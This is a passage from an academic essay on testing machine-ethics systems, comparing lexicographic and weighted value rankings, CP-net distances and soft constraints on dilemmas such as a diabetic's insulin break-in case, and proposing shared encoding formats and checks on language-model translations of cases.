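| Berreby and colleagues' act-utilitarian module | the number of people affected, weights for groups and values | two people are involved | the weights |
| Expected choiceworthiness | credences in theories, and each theory's scores | nothing | all the credences and scores |

Of these inventions, credences and rankings describe the designer or the people concerned, not the case, so a test could supply them separately as settings. Whether Carla's loss is a means to Hal's survival is a question about the case, but answering it requires a theory of causation. Duty levels mix facts about the case with moral judgement. A level of −2 for entering the house combines the fact that Hal had no permission with somebody's judgement that this is serious, so a tester could not change only one of them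 by editing that number.

In the tunnel dilemma, a self-driving car must kill either its passenger or a child. Bjørgen and colleagues record both actions as violations of the passenger's autonomy, because the car takes the choice away from her. This entry is a small invention, since the story doesn't mention her wishes, but it is harmless because it is the same for both actions.

The division of harm into five features can change the decision of a system that simply counts violations. Swerving counts as two harms, one to the owner and one to property, while driving straight counts as one. Each action also violates autonomy, so swerving has three violations and driving straight has two, and the system would drive straight and hit the child. With a single feature for harm, each action would have two violations and the system would have no preference.

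### The same ranking, different answers

Systems can also disagree when the facts and the ranking are identical. Suppose that Hal can either break into Carla's house, which protects life but neither property nor privacy, or stay out, which protects property and privacy but not life. Two systems both rank life highest. One compares the options lexicographically, so it selects breaking in. The other gives the three values weights of 4, 3 and 2 in order of rank and picks the option with the larger total, so it selects staying out, by 5 to 4.

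| Ranking | Lexicographic choice | Total for breaking in | Total for staying out | Weighted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| life ≫ property ≫ privacy | break in | 4 | 5 | stay out |
| life ≫ privacy ≫ property | break in | 4 | 5 | stay out |
| property ≫ life ≫ privacy | stay out | 3 | 6 | stay out |
| privacy ≫ life ≫ property | stay out | 3 | 6 | stay out |
| property ≫ privacy ≫ life | stay out | 2 | 7 | stay out |
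| privacy ≫ property ≫ life | stay out | 2 | 7 | stay out |

The systems give different verdicts under the two of the six rankings that put life first. A value-based argumentation system would give the same verdict as the lexicographic one under all six, if it had one argument for breaking in and two for staying out, with each side attacking the other. The argument for breaking in, which appeals to life, survives only if neither of the other values ranks above life. Two systems with quite different formalisms can therefore agree under every ranking, even though two systems that an engineer could write in the same language disagree under some.

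The weights cause the disagreement. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, breaking in would beat staying out by 4 to 3 whenever life came first, and the weighted system would match the lexicographic one under all six rankings. An engineer can learn from the ranking that life matters more than property, but not whether property and privacy together matter more than life.

Whether this is a disagreement about ethics depends on where the weights came from. If Carla's neighbours considered the question and said that property and privacy together outweigh a life, the weights record a moral view that the ranking left out, though one most people would reject. If an engineer asked only for a ranking and chose 4, 3 and 2 because the program needed numbers, the disagreement comes only from the encoding. The lexicographic system can also encode a view its owner never expressed, since an owner who ranks life first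 has not necessarily agreed that no number of lesser losses could outweigh it.

The choice of case also determines whether a test can detect the difference. In Ana's case, each of the three options fails to protect exactly one value, so both systems pick the option that sacrifices the lowest-ranked value. They agree under all six rankings, so the weighted system would get a perfect score against Ana's answer key. The systems give different answers in the break-in case because it sets one important value against two lesser ones. A test suite for both kinds of system would need cases like the break-in, with two, three or more lesser values on one side.

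### Changing one thing at a time

A test can locate the source of a disagreement if the tester changes only one thing at a time. The tester first keeps the facts fixed and runs every ranking, as in the table above. If the two systems differ only when life comes first, the tester can look for the cause in how they handle those rankings. The tester then keeps each ranking fixed and changes a fact. Suppose Carla keeps her insulin in a communal fridge instead of her house, so that taking it no longer intrudes on her privacy. Both systems now take it under the three rankings that put life above property and leave it under the other three. Their agreement under all six rankings suggests that the earlier disagreement came from adding privacy to property, not from any difference over life.

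Encodings need the same treatment. If two teams each encode the story, a tester can run both encodings on both systems wherever the input formats allow. If every system breaks in with team A's encoding and stays out with team B's, the teams have described different situations, and the tester has learned nothing about the systems' ethics. If one system breaks in with both encodings and the other stays out with both, the difference lies in the systems. A tester could start with Bench-Capon's two versions of the insulin story, which already give different answers under one ranking.

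Putting one case to different systems works only if somebody records how the case was encoded. A published result would have to include the facts as the program received them, the list of values, the rule for combining those values and the source of every number. The encoder could mark each item as stated in the story, inferred from it or invented. An outsider who disputed a result could then examine the invented items first.

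A solver can easily process hundreds of variants of a small case. Most of the work is in encoding them, and systems that need duty levels or utilities would need new numbers for each changed fact. Some comparisons will also remain impossible. A program that stores only violations can't use information about intentions, so a test involving double effect can show that the program lacks the distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm, but not how the program would apply it.

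### Measuring the distance between rankings

A test that only records whether two systems agree gives the same result for a slight difference in priorities as for a complete reversal. For strict rankings, a finer measure is the number of pairs of values that the two rankings put in opposite order. Life ≫ privacy ≫ property differs from life ≫ property ≫ privacy on one pair and from property ≫ privacy ≫ life on all three.

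Many preferences depend on circumstances, however, and a simple list can't express that. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, propose representing moral priorities with CP-nets (conditional preference networks). A CP-net consists of features, such as whom a robot calls, and a table for each feature that gives the preferred value. The preference can depend on other features, called its parents. Suppose a robot must decide whom to call for Ana and whether to tell her daughter:

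```
ambulance ≻ neighbour
if ambulance:  tell ≻ don't tell
if neighbour:  don't tell ≻ tell
```

The first line means that an outcome with the ambulance is better than one with the neighbour if the two are otherwise the same. Changing one feature to a less preferred value is called a worsening flip. One outcome is better than another if a chain of worsening flips leads from the better to the worse. Here the chain passes through all four outcomes:

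ambulance and tell ≻ ambulance and don't tell ≻ neighbour and don't tell ≻ neighbour and tell

Loreggia and colleagues suggest that a society could adopt a reference "moral CP-net" and judge other preferences by their distance from it. They take the idea from Amartya Sen, who argued that morality requires people to rank preference orderings. A hospital could use this distance to score how adequate a system is, if it had a reference it was willing to defend. Two developers could also measure the distance between their systems without a reference.

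Defining the distance is the hard part, because a small change to the tables can reverse the preference between many pairs of outcomes. Changing the robot's first line to neighbour ≻ ambulance reverses its preference in four of the six pairs. If only the second line changes, so that the robot prefers not to tell the daughter about an ambulance, one pair is reversed and another can no longer be compared. Loreggia and colleagues cite earlier work finding that a change's effect depends partly on the feature's position in the network. Here the first line matters more because the other two depend on it. In 2017 they knew of one proposed distance between CP-nets, but it ignored differences between the resulting orderings.

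Counting reversed pairs of outcomes avoids that problem but soon requires a lot of computation. Ten features with two values each produce 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs, and Loreggia and colleagues warn that comparing even one pair can be computationally very hard. Finding the best outcome is easy when no feature depends on itself through a chain of parents, because the program can fill in the preferred values in order, starting with the features that have no parents.

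CP-nets also can't express every ordering, as Loreggia and colleagues acknowledge, and the break-in case is an example. Suppose the features are whether life, property and privacy are protected, and protection is always better than its absence. Breaking in protects only life and staying out protects the other two, so no chain of worsening flips leads from either option to the other, and the network doesn't rank them. All six rankings produce this same network, so the distance measure would be zero for two robots with opposite priorities. A tester would have to add the relative importance of the features, which a basic CP-net omits.

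Even a sound measure of the distance between value rankings would not predict behaviour. Life ≫ privacy ≫ property and privacy ≫ life ≫ property differ by one swap, but a Hal who decides lexicographically breaks in under the first and stays out under the second. Privacy ≫ life ≫ property and property ≫ privacy ≫ life differ by two swaps, but he stays out under both. A hospital would therefore need to know which pairs of values are swapped as well as how many.

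### A common format

The summary of Sergot's seminar, Schloss Dagstuhl's *Engineering Moral Agents* (2016), called for a comprehensive "data base" of moral dilemmas that researchers could use as benchmarks when formalising moral reasoning. Two years later, Bjørgen and colleagues presented a repository whose records had fields for features and logic. They hoped researchers would store several formal versions of the same dilemma there and so move towards a standard. They encoded the tunnel dilemma for both learning systems and logic-based ones to show that a general format was feasible, but they did not claim that their format was the best.

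A shared format would also need a way to mark information the story leaves out, because a system that reads "not stated" as "no violation" may treat an unknown risk as safe.

Soft constraints, another formalism that Loreggia and colleagues consider, suggest how a format could keep the case separate from the ethics. A soft constraint assigns a score to a combination of choices instead of simply allowing or forbidding it. The general structure is

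⟨A, +, ×, 0, 1⟩

where A is the set of scores, × combines scores from different constraints, + picks the better of two scores, and 0 and 1 are the worst and best scores. Replacing the operations produces a different way of deciding. In the weighted version, × adds up costs and + selects the smaller total, which Loreggia and colleagues consider natural for utilitarianism. In the fuzzy version, × takes the lowest score and + selects the higher, so the worst violation determines the value of the whole option. Ordinary hard constraints, where an option either passes or fails, suit theories of duty. An action is permissible if it satisfies all the constraints and obligatory if it is the only one that does.

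In the break-in case, suppose the loss of life has a weight of 4, the loss of property 3 and the loss of privacy 2. The weighted version selects staying out, because the loss of life totals 4 while the losses of property and privacy from breaking in total 5. A version that compares only the worst loss under each option selects breaking in, because 3 is less than 4. If hard constraints protect all three values, neither option is permissible. A tester could write down the losses once and apply all three rules to them, and any difference in the answers would come from the rule.

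A list of losses wouldn't work for every system, because it doesn't record the means and ends needed to apply the doctrine of double effect. A practical format would probably have a basic layer describing the actions, people and consequences, with further layers adding causes, intentions or numerical scores for the systems that need them. Two systems could then be given the same case in the layers they both use, and a report could identify the layer where the overlap ended.

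### Translating cases automatically

People would still have to write the layers. A language model could draft them, but a tester would have to know how often it got them wrong and whether the errors mattered.

How often a language model's code runs is a poor measure of how faithfully the model translates a case, because a program can run without errors and still omit the fact that Carla is diabetic. Similarity to a reference text is not much better, since "Hal may take it" and "Hal may not take it" differ by only one word.

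Accuracy on single facts can also be misleading. If a translator got each fact right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would encode all ten facts of a case correctly only about 60% of the time. But many of the errors would be harmless, such as a wrong street name. It is more useful to measure how often the translation changes a verdict. A tester could do this by having several people agree on an encoding, running it and the automatic one through the same solver with the same rankings, and counting the verdicts that differ.

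The tester could also reword the story without changing its facts, translate each version into the system's formalism, and compare the verdicts. Translations made by people should be checked the same way. If rewording changed a system's answer under two of the six rankings, a disagreement between two robots under two rankings would not be evidence that their ethics differ, because translation alone could produce it.
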